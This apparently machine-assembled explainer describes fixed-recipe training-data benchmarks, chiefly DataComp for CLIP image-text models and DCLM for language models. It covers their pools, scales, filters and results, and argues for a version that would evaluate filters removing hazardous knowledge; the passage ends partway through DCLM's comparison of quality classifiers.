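# Fixed-recipe benchmarks for training data: DataComp, DCLM and the case for a hazard-filter version

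## What it means to freeze the training recipe and vary only the data

In a fixed-recipe benchmark for training data, every entrant trains the same model with the same code and the same amount of computation, and may change only the training data. DataComp (2023) applies this design to models that match images with text, and DataComp for Language Models, or DCLM (2024), applies it to models that produce text. Researchers built both to find data that make models more capable. It is an open question whether the same design could also compare filters that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

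A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens of text. Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from captioned images instead. Training moves the numerical representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

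Developers take training text from web crawls, which are automated downloads of enormous numbers of pages, and very often from the public archive Common Crawl. Raw crawl text mixes articles and forum posts with page menus, error messages, stock tickers, spam and many duplicates, so developers filter it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, surveys the usual kinds of filter. Some are crude rules, such as dropping any document whose lines average more than 100 characters. Others detect the language, remove near-duplicates, or score each page with a small trained model.

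Suppose two groups each publish a filtered dataset, and the model trained on the first one scores higher. The first dataset may be better, but its makers may also have used a larger model, trained it for longer, or chosen a better learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model). As Li and colleagues point out, researchers who propose new datasets tend to use the same tests but different architectures, compute or hyperparameters (training settings chosen before a run). Readers then can't tell what caused the gain.

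*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) includes figures that show how comparing datasets across different training recipes can mislead. LAION-2B is a public collection of 2.3 billion image-text pairs, and OpenAI's proprietary set for CLIP has 0.4 billion. With the same architecture and compute, the model trained on LAION-2B scored 73.1% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and the model trained on OpenAI's set scored 75.5%. A LAION-2B model with a bigger architecture and about nine times the compute scored 78.5%. Comparing only the 78.5% and the 75.5% would rank LAION-2B above OpenAI's set, the reverse of the matched comparison.

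Outsiders often cannot rerun the comparison. The developers of the Llama, Mistral and Gemma language models, for example, released the weights but not the training sets.

### The design as a formula

The remedy is to hold everything except the data constant:

score(D) = E(A(D; r, C))

An entrant proposes a dataset D, and the procedure A trains a model on it. The training recipe consists of r, which covers the architecture, training code and hyperparameters, and the compute budget C. A set of tests E then gives the model a score, usually an average over many tasks. The organisers fix r, C and E, so the entrant controls only D. If D₁ scores higher than D₂, the difference must come from the data or from chance.

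Two training runs on the same dataset produce slightly different models, because each run starts from random weights and sees the data in a random order. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same notation, writing θ(D; λ) for a model trained on dataset D with hyperparameters λ, and leaves out the randomness for simplicity. A narrow win needs repeated runs to confirm it, and Li and colleagues concede that they could not study run-to-run variation sufficiently.

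The formula also shows that a score describes a dataset under one recipe. Only experiments can show whether D₁ would still win with a different r or a larger C.

In ordinary machine-learning benchmarks, everyone gets the same dataset and competes by changing the model and how they train it. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) calls these benchmarks model-centric. It uses "data-centric" for benchmarks that fix the model and training method and have entrants change the dataset.

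### What an entrant does

An entry to DataComp or DCLM takes four steps.

1. Choose a compute scale, which is a preset combination of model size, training budget and pool size. The training budget is the number of samples or tokens that the model sees in training, counting repeats. DataComp has four scales, and a single run costs from 4 to about 40,000 hours of work by one Nvidia A100 processor. DCLM has five, from 26 to 7,300 hours on the newer H100. The cheap end exists so that groups without a large cluster can take part.
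2. Build a dataset. In the filtering track, entrants may use only the candidate pool, a fixed and largely uncurated collection that the organisers supply. Each benchmark also has a track in which they may add data from elsewhere: Bring Your Own Data in DataComp, the mixing track in DCLM. A DataComp filtering entry is simply a list of identifiers of image-text pairs, and an entrant may list the same pair more than once to give it extra weight.
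3. Train a model on that dataset with the supplied code. The DataComp rules forbid any change to the architecture, the optimiser, the hyperparameters or the number of training steps. Entrants to DCLM must also use the organisers' own script for cutting text into tokens and shuffling it.
4. Run the supplied tests, 38 tasks in DataComp and 53 in DCLM. Entrants may not use the test data to choose their training data. Gadre and colleagues draw the line with an example: a filter may search captions for "triceratops" because ImageNet has a class of that name, but its designer may not look at a model's predictions on the test pictures.

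All the invention goes into the second step. The other three ought to be dull.

DataComp fixes the pool of raw data and the training compute, but lets entrants choose the size of their final dataset. Gadre and colleagues considered comparing only datasets of equal size, because larger datasets often make better models. They rejected this because how much of a crawl to keep is one of the curator's main decisions, and what really limits a curator is the raw data available to pick from and the compute available for training.

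The number of passes the model makes over a dataset is the training budget divided by the dataset's size. At DataComp's largest scale, the budget is 12.8 billion samples, so a filtered set of 6.4 billion pairs gets two passes, a set of 3.2 billion gets four, and both runs use the same compute. If each set got a single pass, the larger one would receive twice the compute, and the scores would reflect that difference as well as the data. Under the fixed budget, a stricter filter yields cleaner data but more repetition, and the score reflects the net effect. Several of the DataComp experiments found that the smaller set can score higher.

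How soon an entrant has to repeat data depends on the pool's size relative to the training budget. In DataComp the two are equal at every scale, so an entrant who discards any data has to repeat some of the rest. DCLM's pools hold about 57 times as many tokens as the model is trained on, so an entrant can discard 98% of the pool before having to repeat any text.

Li and colleagues also require entrants at each DCLM scale to use the pool assigned to it, both to keep the comparison fair and to keep the winning filters useful. The smallest scale trains on about 8 billion tokens, while the largest pool holds about 16 trillion. An entrant who could use the largest pool at the smallest scale might win with a filter that keeps less than a thousandth of the text. That filter could never supply the trillions of tokens that a large model needs.

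### Forerunners

The idea is older than DataComp, though the earlier versions were small. In the Data-Centric AI competition, which Mazumder and colleagues describe as the trial run for their own work, entrants received a fixed image classifier and a flawed set of handwritten-style Roman numerals to improve. The competition capped the size of the submitted dataset, which served the same purpose as the training budget in DataComp. Entrants raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% by changing only the data, compared with human performance of 90.2%. Automated methods for selecting images and generating altered copies did better than correcting wrong labels, the approach the organisers had expected to win.

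DataPerf followed with five benchmarks that have fixed architectures, hyperparameters and metrics. In the speech task, entrants search a large, noisy collection of spoken words for examples to train a simple classifier to recognise five target words in each of three languages. Each language has two leaderboards, one allowing at most 25 training examples and the other at most 60. In another task, entrants rank possibly mislabelled pictures in the order someone should check them. The score is the share that needs checking before the classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it would reach on clean data. A random order required checking 51.75% of the pictures, and the best supplied baseline 15.54%.

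For that task, entrants upload a program, which the server runs on problems they have never seen. Mazumder and colleagues also planned a "Closed Division", in which the training data would stay hidden and entrants would submit only an algorithm. This would be attractive for a benchmark whose documents are too dangerous to hand out.

Eyuboglu, Karlas and colleagues (2022) presented a similar collection, *dcbench*, at a database workshop. Its documentation lists three tasks, of which minimal data selection is the closest to DataComp. This task fixes the architecture and an accuracy threshold, and entrants look for the smallest subset of the training data that reaches the threshold. DataComp entrants, by contrast, choose the size and maximise the score. The entry is again a list of identifiers, according to dcbench's *Tasks* page. Another task comprises 1,023 separate problems in which entrants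 look for subgroups that a trained model handles badly. In the third, they have a fixed budget for cleaning flawed training data.

The BabyLM challenge began with nearly the opposite design. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) invited researchers to train language models on roughly the amount of language that a child meets before adolescence. The two main tracks fixed the corpus at about 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech, but entrants could choose the model, the hyperparameters and the number of passes over the data. In a third track, called Loose, they could also choose the data, up to 100 million words, so a good result there could come from either the data or the model. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the challenge drew 31 papers and that the best overall results came from a new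 model architecture, LTG-BERT, which is about what one would expect from a contest that fixes the data.

BabyLM's rules have since moved closer to DataComp's. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) let entrants assemble their own datasets within the word limit. Entries with more compute tended to do better that year, which favoured rich laboratories, so the organisers capped how many words a model could see in training. Under the current rules, set out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the leaderboard admits only models that have seen at most 100 million words in the small track and a billion in the others, counting repeats. That allows ten passes over the standard corpora. BabyLM now has something close to a training budget, but entrants still choose their own models, so a winning score cannot be credited to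 the data. Its runs are also small compared with DCLM's, the smallest of which use 8.2 billion tokens.

### Quality filters and hazard filters

Most of the filters entrants have tried in DataComp and DCLM are quality filters, which keep documents that their designers expect to raise general test scores. A hazard filter removes documents that its designer expects to teach a dangerous capability, such as how to make a biological weapon. The target knowledge is the knowledge that a hazard filter should keep out of the model. In the DCLM paper, Li and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to improve performance from methods with other purposes, such as removing copyrighted text, toxic speech, private information and test questions. Hazard filters belong in the second group, although the paper does not list them there. Li and colleagues consider this group less relevant to their own work but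 important in practice, and they name safety as one direction in which the benchmark could grow.

Quality filtering and hazard filtering can conflict over a single page. Many quality filters would keep a clear, well-edited laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen, but a hazard filter has to remove it. The two also need different tests. One score is enough to judge a quality filter, since higher is better, but a hazard filter needs at least two, because performance on the targeted knowledge should fall while general performance stays the same. With only the first score, a filter that deleted all of biology would appear to work very well.

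Missed documents also probably matter more for a hazard filter than for a quality filter. A few thousand bad pages barely change the average quality of the training data, but a hazard filter that misses a few thousand dangerous pages may have failed, depending on how little text a model needs to learn the subject. The frozen recipe does suit hazard filters very well in one respect. It keeps the amount of training the same when documents are removed, so shorter training cannot explain a loss of general ability in the filtered model.

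## DataComp: choosing image-text pairs for a fixed CLIP model

Every DataComp entrant trains a version of CLIP, the image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. The way CLIP learns explains much of what the benchmark's organisers found about data.

### How CLIP learns

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The two lists have the same length so that CLIP can compare them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

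Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption. Training it on an easier task, matching each caption in a batch to its image, was about twelve times as efficient.

Suppose a batch contains B pairs. The model computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i with every caption j, which gives B² numbers, and training lowers this loss:

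L = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log(σᵢᵢ / Σⱼ σᵢⱼ) + log(σᵢᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼᵢ) ], where σᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption i. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. A model that cannot tell the captions apart gives each of them a probability of 1/B, so its loss is log B, or about 8.3 for a batch of 4,096. The loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the right matches. (The formula in the DataComp paper lacks the logarithm and the minus sign, which is presumably a slip, since the paper describes the same method.)

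CLIP's loss treats every caption as a correct description of its image, but raw web captions often aren't. One pair in DataComp's pool, for example, matches a photo of a bicycle with the caption "IMG_2187.jpg". Duplicates can also do harm, because if two copies of a pair land in one batch, the model has to push an image away from its own caption.

A trained CLIP model can classify images without training on labeled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort pictures into dogs and frogs, a user feeds "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog" to the text encoder, then assigns each picture to the class whose text embedding is more similar to the picture's embedding. Researchers can therefore run dozens of tests on one model without training it further.

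Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI never released this dataset, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the public LAION collections as the most common substitute. DataComp's organisers needed a much larger open collection with as little quality filtering as possible, so that entrants could filter it themselves.

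### Making CommonPool

CommonPool is the candidate pool for the filtering track. To build it, Gadre and colleagues collected image links and their alt-text, the description a web page attaches to an image, from Common Crawl's files from 2014 to November 2022. After removing exact repeats, they had about 88 billion candidate pairs. They tried to download around 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion.

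Gadre and colleagues then ran two filters for sexual or otherwise unsafe material. The first used a language model called Detoxify to score each caption for obscenity, threats, insults and similar categories, and they dropped any caption that scored above 0.1 in any category. They chose that threshold by checking samples by hand. It missed some innuendo and some captions in other languages, but a threshold of 0.01 would have flagged a third of all captions as obscene. The second filter, an image classifier, correctly classified 97.4% of the pictures in its own test set. Together the filters removed about 19% of the pairs, leaving 13.6 billion. All entrants start from this filtered pool, so DataComp cannot compare other ways of removing unsafe material, and a benchmark for hazard filters would have to leave the dangerous material in the pool.

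DataComp next checked the downloads for contamination, the presence of test images in the training data. A copy-detection model flagged about 3% of the downloads as near-duplicates of test images. The same model found 80% of the altered copies in a public copy-detection test, so some test images probably remain in CommonPool. About 13.1 billion pairs were left, and a random 12.8 billion of them became the largest pool. Each smaller pool is a random subset of the next larger one.

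The download tool also blurs faces. In a check on 3,293 images, its detector found every clearly visible face in about 91% of the images that had any. Blurring lowered ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 28.7% to 28.2% with one filter and from 20.9% to 19.6% with another.

### Scales and tests

| Scale | Image encoder | Pool size, and samples seen in training | Compute (multiply-accumulate operations) | A100 hours | Storage for images |
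|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | ViT-B/32 | 12.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 to 8 | 450 GB |
| medium | ViT-B/32 | 128 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 80 | 4.5 TB |
| large | ViT-B/16 | 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 45 TB |
| xlarge | ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | about 40,000 | 450 TB |

The image encoders are Vision Transformers (ViT), which cut a picture into square patches. In their names, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. Smaller patches require more computation because each image is cut into more of them. Gadre and colleagues report 4 hours for the smallest scale in the paper, while Ilharco (2023), in *ANNOUNCING DATACOMP*, gives about 8.

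Both tracks, filtering and Bring Your Own Data, use these four scales and the same 38 tests. Thirty-five are classification tasks, on subjects from pets and aircraft to satellite photos and tumour tissue. In two more, the model must find the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption, and the last is a word-association task with images. Most are scored by accuracy, but the test on household objects photographed around the world uses only the accuracy for the income group on which the model does worst.

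DataComp's main score is the unweighted average of the 38 results. ImageNet and five of its variants make up almost a sixth of that average. Every model scored close to random guessing on five tests, but leaving them out made no substantial difference. Across the baselines, the average has a correlation of 0.99 with ImageNet accuracy, although some individual tests have almost no correlation with it, or a negative one.

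An average like this is poor at detecting the loss of one narrow skill, which is what a hazard filter should cause. If a filter took a model's accuracy on traffic signs from 50% to zero, the average would fall by only 0.013, the same as the gap between the two best filters at the largest scale. According to the DataComp code repository, changing only the random seed can move the average by up to 0.006 and typically moves ImageNet accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

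### The baseline filters

Gadre and colleagues ran more than three hundred baseline experiments. They tried many ideas at the small and medium scales, tested the best of them at the large scale, and ran only a handful at xlarge. Most of the baselines are variations on a few simple filters.

Basic filtering applies rules that don't depend on what the image shows. The caption must be in English and have more than two words and more than five characters. The image's shorter side must exceed 200 pixels, and its longer side must be less than three times the shorter. About 23% of the pool passes.

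CLIP-score filtering checks whether the caption fits the picture. An existing CLIP model from OpenAI embeds both, and the filter keeps the pairs with the highest cosine similarity. With ViT-L/14, keeping the top 30% means accepting similarities above 0.243. The earlier filter used to build LAION-2B was stricter and keeps about 10% of CommonPool. It requires an English caption and a similarity above 0.28 according to the smaller ViT-B/32.

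Text-based filtering keeps English captions that mention something in ImageNet-21K, a catalogue of about 21,000 kinds of object. It looks up each word in the dictionary database WordNet, takes the most likely meaning, and checks whether that meaning is in the catalogue. About a quarter of the pool passes.

Image-based filtering looks for pictures that resemble those in ImageNet:

1. Discard the pairs whose captions are very short or not in English.
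2. Embed the remaining images with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and sort the embeddings into 100,000 clusters.
3. Embed ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and find the nearest cluster for each.
4. Keep every image in the pool that belongs to one of those clusters.

This keeps about 23% of the pool. DataComp's rules allow it because the filter uses ImageNet's training images and never its test images.

The most successful baseline keeps only the pairs that pass both the image-based filter and the 30% CLIP-score filter. At the xlarge scale, 1.4 billion pairs pass both, about 11% of the pool. Gadre and colleagues released them as DataComp-1B.

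More elaborate schemes did worse. In one, Gadre and colleagues used an object detector to label the medium pool, then rebalanced the data so that each kind of object appeared equally often. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 17.6% to 3.8%. They suspect that the rebalancing repeated pairs with rare objects so many times that the model often contrasted those pairs with their own copies.

### Results at the largest scale

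| Training data, ViT-L/14 | Pairs | Passes over the data | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, no filter | 12.8 billion | 1 | 72.3% | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| CommonPool, LAION-2B rule | 1.3 billion | about 10 | 75.5% | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| CommonPool, top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 3.3 | 76.4% | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| DataComp-1B (both filters) | 1.4 billion | about 9 | 79.2% | 0.608 | 0.663 |
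| OpenAI's dataset | 0.4 billion | 32 | 75.5% | 0.543 | 0.617 |

All five models had the same architecture and compute. Choosing the data well added 6.9 points on ImageNet over the unfiltered pool, and DataComp-1B beat OpenAI's private dataset by 3.7 points. It also did slightly better than a larger model trained on LAION-2B with nine times the compute, which scored 78.5%. On the 38-test average, DataComp-1B gained only 4.2 points over the unfiltered pool, and the LAION-2B rule did best on retrieval. This is not surprising, since half of the winning filter selects pictures that look like ImageNet.

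Size cannot explain why DataComp-1B outperformed OpenAI's dataset. When Gadre and colleagues cut their data to the same 400 million pairs, the model still reached 76.3%. Smaller models also scored higher when trained on DataComp-1B than on OpenAI's dataset, by 5.9 points for ViT-B/32 and 5.2 for ViT-B/16.

The exact size of the lead is less certain, because the fifth row is OpenAI's own model and not a new run under DataComp's recipe. At xlarge, DataComp uses batches of 90,112 pairs, against OpenAI's 32,768, and a higher learning rate. Results for LAION-2B suggest that such details matter. The usual figure for a ViT-L/14 trained on 13 billion samples of that dataset is 73.1%, from earlier work. Gadre and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data at their xlarge scale, with nearly the same amount of training, and got 75.7%. DataComp-1B's lead over LAION-2B is therefore 3.5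 points under a matched recipe, not the 6.1 that the paper highlights, and part of the 3.7-point lead over OpenAI's model may also come from the recipe. The first four rows are the safest comparison because they share one recipe.

DataComp-1B also owes something to OpenAI's private data. Both halves of the winning filter run on CLIP models that OpenAI trained on it.

### Why keeping about 30% worked best

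The clearest evidence about filtering comes from comparing CLIP-score filters with random subsets of the same size. These are the ImageNet accuracies at the medium scale, where the unfiltered pool gives 17.6%:

| Share of pool kept | Random subset | Highest CLIP scores (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| about 30% | 15.5% (25% kept) | 27.3% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 19.8% |
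| 1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Discarding data means repeating the rest, so the random column shows the harm from repetition alone. Two passes over half the pool are almost as good as one pass over all of it, but a hundred passes over 1% are useless. The other column also includes the benefit of better-matched captions. Raising the threshold helps until the loss of variety outweighs the gain in quality, at around 30%.

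That optimum depends on the training budget. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal (2024) found that on DataComp's medium pool, training on the unfiltered data beats training on LAION-filtered data once the model has seen more than 450 million samples. By then, a model trained on the 13 million pairs that pass LAION's filter has seen each pair about 35 times, while one trained on the whole pool has seen each pair only three or four times. The ranking of filters can also change with scale. At DataComp's small scale, for instance, filtering by CLIP score alone beat the combined filter.

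At the large scale, discarding half of the pool at random lowered ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 45.3%. A hazard filter that removes a few percent of a pool should therefore do little harm by shrinking the pool. If general ability does fall, the more likely reason is that the filter removed data important to that ability.

### Adding data from elsewhere

In the Bring Your Own Data track, Gadre and colleagues tried existing public collections, such as CC12M (pairs from web pages), RedCaps (Reddit posts) and photos from the image library Shutterstock. At the small scale, training on CC12M alone gave 9.9% on ImageNet, while the best filter of CommonPool gave 5.6%. At the medium scale, a mixture of CC12M, RedCaps and 15 million LAION pairs reached 37.6%, compared with 30.5% for the best filter.

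Adding outside data helped less as the pool grew. Slides by Gadre and colleagues from October 2023 show that adding four outside sources to the best filtered set raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.1% to 65.6% at the large scale, but left it at 79.2% at xlarge. The four sources contain about 100 million pairs, less than 1% of the largest pool. With the weaker CLIP-score filter, including six copies of them raised ImageNet accuracy at xlarge by 1.2 points, but the 38-test average did not improve and retrieval got worse.

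More data could also make the model worse. At the large scale, adding LAION-COCO, a set of 600 million images with machine-written captions, to the CLIP-filtered pool lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.8% to 52.2%.

### Open image-text datasets in 2025 and 2026

DataComp-1B's 79.2% was a record in 2023 for its model size and training budget, but other models have since scored higher. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) lists 81.4% for a ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B, an open dataset chosen by a trained filtering network. That network had trained on ImageNet, which probably helps on this test. SigLIP 2, a model of similar size trained on far more samples from a closed dataset of 10 billion pairs, reached 82.4%.

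Nezhurina and colleagues also compared datasets in a more thorough way than DataComp does. They trained models of many sizes on varying numbers of samples and fitted a curve to the error rate:

error(C) = A(C + B)^−α + E

C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A, B and α describe how the rest declines as compute grows. Comparing whole curves reduces the risk of favoring a dataset that looks good at only one scale. DataComp-1B beat Re-LAION, a version of LAION-2B revised for safety, on ImageNet, and the two were about equal on retrieval. DFN beat both on both tasks, though Nezhurina and colleagues trained on it only up to about 300 million samples. From their smaller runs, they predicted 79.6% for DataComp's xlarge model, close to the 79.2% that Gadre and colleagues measured.

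They then kept DataComp-1B as the dataset and changed the model to one that also learns to write captions. It scored 80.3%, below the 82% their curve had predicted for training without repeated data. They attribute the shortfall to the roughly nine passes over 1.4 billion pairs, and think testing such predictions at this scale requires larger open datasets.

Existing image-text datasets are shrinking because most consist of links to images, and those images disappear. Nezhurina and colleagues found about 30% of the links dead in both Re-LAION and DFN-2B. For CommonPool, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 98.3 million of the medium pool's 128 million images were still accessible, and *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives 99.6 million. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports obtaining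 a larger share of the small pool, 11.49 million of 12.8 million images.

Two entrants who download CommonPool at different times therefore no longer filter exactly the same pool. Judging by the random subsets, losing a quarter of it by chance should barely change a score. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a privacy audit of CommonPool, found that the losses are not entirely random. The missing images had slightly higher CLIP scores on average and contained more faces, so small differences between old and new leaderboard entries deserve some suspicion. One remedy is to share stored copies. The experiments in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), for example, use 2021 copies of two older datasets.

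Researchers still use DataComp's data heavily, often for purposes other than the competition. *SuperCLIP* (2025) tests a new training method on about 1.3 billion of DataComp's image-text pairs. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a corpus of 325.6 million rewritten captions whose largest source is DataComp. Newer collections use other material. *DanQing* (2026) offers Chinese image-text pairs, which DataComp's English-only filters would have removed. *LAION-BVD* (2026) gathers 13 million hours of video, generates captions for 300 million frames, and compares the result with other datasets by training CLIP models on each with the same settings.

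## DCLM: choosing web text for a fixed language model

DCLM applies DataComp's design to text. Entrants filter web pages instead of captioned images, then train a Transformer language model of the same general kind as GPT-2 and Llama. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, which took roughly 1.2 million H100 hours. Many of them changed only one step of the data pipeline.

### The pool and the five scales

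The candidate pool, DCLM-Pool, contains 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents, taken from all of Common Crawl's archives for 2013 to 2022. Li and colleagues stopped at 2022 to avoid large amounts of text written by language models and to reserve later crawls for future tests.

DataComp removed unsafe pairs and near-copies of test images before releasing CommonPool. DCLM-Pool was not cleaned in this way, so it still contains private information, toxic text and test questions, and presumably the pages that a hazard filter would have to find.

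| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours | Pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
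| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. At a "1x" scale, the model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be close to optimal for a given amount of compute. The smallest model has 412 million parameters, so it trains on 8.2 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run takes about 6 × 412 million × 8.2 billion, or 2.0 × 10¹⁹, operations.

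Each pool is a random subset of DCLM-Pool with about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on. The smallest pool has 469 billion tokens for a training run of 8.2 billion, and the largest has 15.7 trillion for a run of 276 billion. Limiting the pool size rules out filters too strict to supply enough data for a large model. Li and colleagues also wanted the pools to be realistic to download and store. Their best filter keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. At that rate, each pool yields about nine tenths of the tokens needed for training, so a baseline run makes roughly one pass over its data.

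These scales come from the revised paper of April 2025. The first version, from June 2024, had a scale called 1B-5x in place of 3B-1x, and some of its results differ. In July 2024, the code repository of Li and colleagues listed the smallest pool as only 137 billion tokens, about 17 times the training budget. Scores from that period may not be comparable with later ones.

### Three measures

The first measure is accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects. The model sees five solved examples before each question. A model that guesses at random gets about 25%.

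The second, CORE, averages scores on 22 tasks that Li and colleagues chose because they give a fairly steady signal even for small models. These tasks include school science questions, quiz-show questions, reading comprehension and language identification. The third, EXTENDED, averages scores on all 53 tasks. It adds MMLU, arithmetic word problems and graduate-level science questions, among others.

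Guessing earns 50% on a two-option test and almost nothing on a test with free-form answers, so a plain average would mix unlike numbers. CORE and EXTENDED therefore rescale each task first:

rescaled score = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

For example, a 7B-2x model answered 77.9% of questions correctly on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday reasoning. Its rescaled score is (0.779 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.705, or 70.5 on the paper's 0-to-100 scale. The same accuracy on a two-option test would give 55.8. Guessing gives 0 on either test.

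MMLU scores don't help entrants compare datasets at the three smallest scales. Models trained on the best DCLM dataset scored 25.5%, 23.8% and 25.2% at those scales, about what guessing would score, then 42.2% at 7B-1x and 51.9% at 7B-2x. A hazard-filter benchmark that tested dangerous knowledge with the same kind of question would have the same problem. Below 7B, the filtered and unfiltered models would both be guessing, so every filter would seem to work perfectly.

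A different way of scoring helps a little. The usual method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D. An alternative tool, LightEval, compares the probabilities of the full answer texts, and 1B models score above chance with it. But it separates strong models less well. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scored between 43% and 44% under LightEval, compared with between 56% and 62% under the usual method.

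### Extracting and cleaning the text

To choose a starting point, Li and colleagues trained 7B-1x models on four existing datasets. RefinedWeb, which uses only Common Crawl, scored 36.9 on CORE. RedPajama (35.3), Dolma (35.0) and C4 (34.2) scored lower, although RedPajama and Dolma also include hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia. Li and colleagues therefore rebuilt RefinedWeb's pipeline and improved it step by step.

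The first step extracts the text from each page's HTML. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these keep the menus, adverts and copyright lines. In one example, a short 1990 *New York Times* list of flea markets comes with the site's whole navigation menu. Two extraction tools, resiliparse and trafilatura, remove most of this and cut the average page to less than half its length. At the 1B-1x scale, they gave CORE scores of 24.1 and 24.5 respectively, compared with 20.7 for the ready-made files. DCLM uses resiliparse, which is eight times as fast as trafilatura. Entrants may extract the text from the original HTML with a different method.

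DCLM next applies RefinedWeb's rules, which drop pages that are not in English, come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, or are repetitive. Other rules filter pages by features such as average word length and the number of ellipses. About 20% of the documents remain.

### Removing duplicates

RefinedWeb removes duplicates with two established methods. MinHash finds pairs of documents that share most of their short phrases, and suffix arrays find long passages that occur more than once. Both take a lot of computation on the roughly 70 terabytes of text that reach this step, so DCLM uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which phrases have already appeared. The filter flags every repeated phrase, but in DCLM it also wrongly flags about 1% of new ones.

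The procedure handles documents one after another:

1. Split the document into paragraphs and each paragraph into overlapping runs of 13 tokens.
2. Look up each run in the Bloom filter.
3. If more than 80% of a paragraph's runs are already there, delete the paragraph. Otherwise, add its new runs to the filter.
4. If more than 80% of the whole document's runs were already there, delete the document.

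Because of the 80% threshold, false alarms rarely cause a document to be removed. Suppose a document has 100 runs, 60 of which had appeared earlier. The Bloom filter would have to falsely flag at least 20 of the other 40 to remove the document, and Li and colleagues calculate that the probability of this is below one in 100 million.

At the 1B-1x scale, CORE rose from 24.7 without deduplication to 26.8 with the Bloom filter. The older methods combined with exact matching also reached 26.8. At 7B-2x, CORE was 45.3 with the Bloom filter and 45.5 with MinHash and suffix arrays.

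The Bloom filter's minimum paragraph length mattered far more than the choice of deduplication method. An earlier version of the filter checked paragraphs as short as five tokens, and a 7B-2x model trained on the resulting data scored 32.5% on MMLU. With a minimum of 13 tokens, the model scored 44.3%. The CORE scores were much closer, at 44.5 and 45.3. (The two runs also divided the data into different numbers of chunks, which probably explains little of the MMLU gap.) Short lines are often repeated for good reason. "1 stick of butter" occurs in many recipes, and deleting it leaves each of them incomplete. Multiple-choice questions also consist of short lines. CORE, like DataComp's 38-test average, can hide serious damage to a single ability.

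### The quality classifier

After deduplication, about 14% of the original documents remain. A quality classifier then keeps the best tenth of these, leaving 1.4%. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing pages at the 1B-1x scale:

| Method | Pages it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | everything that passed the earlier steps | 27.5 |
| PageRank | pages on sites that many other sites link to | 26.1 |
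| Semantic deduplication | pages whose meaning is not too close to another page's | 27.1 |
| Embedding classifier | pages whose embeddings resemble those of good examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | pages that a 7B language model rates as suitable for training | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | pages whose words a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k logits | pages whose words are among the small model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
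| fastText | pages whose words and word pairs resemble those of good examples | 30.2 |

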